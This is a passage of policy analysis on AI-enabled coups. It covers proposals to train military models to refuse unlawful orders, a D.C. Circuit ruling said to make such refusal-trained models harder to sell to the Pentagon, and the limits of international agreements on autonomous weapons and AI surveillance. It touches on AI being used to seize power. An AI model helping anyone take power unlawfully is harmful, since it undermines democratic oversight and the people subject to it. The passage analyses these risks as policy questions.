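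Researchers have proposed training models to refuse unlawful orders as one safeguard against AI-enabled coups. This could protect people even when every supplier has agreed to serve the government. The D.C. Circuit's decision makes such models harder to sell to the Pentagon. If the restrictions trained into Claude can support a finding of national security risk, a supplier whose model refuses orders it classifies as illegal could face the same finding. Congress could prevent this by requiring such refusals in military AI and deciding who may test and change them.

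An international agreement is the only remedy on the list that could restrain the United States and China equally, but the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have so far produced only a plan for more drafting. Governments agree more easily when they have little to give up. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but neither government wanted to hand over those decisions anyway. An agreement against using AI to watch and punish political opponents would require China's leaders to give up a tool they already use every day and to let foreign inspectors examine the police systems they most want to hide.
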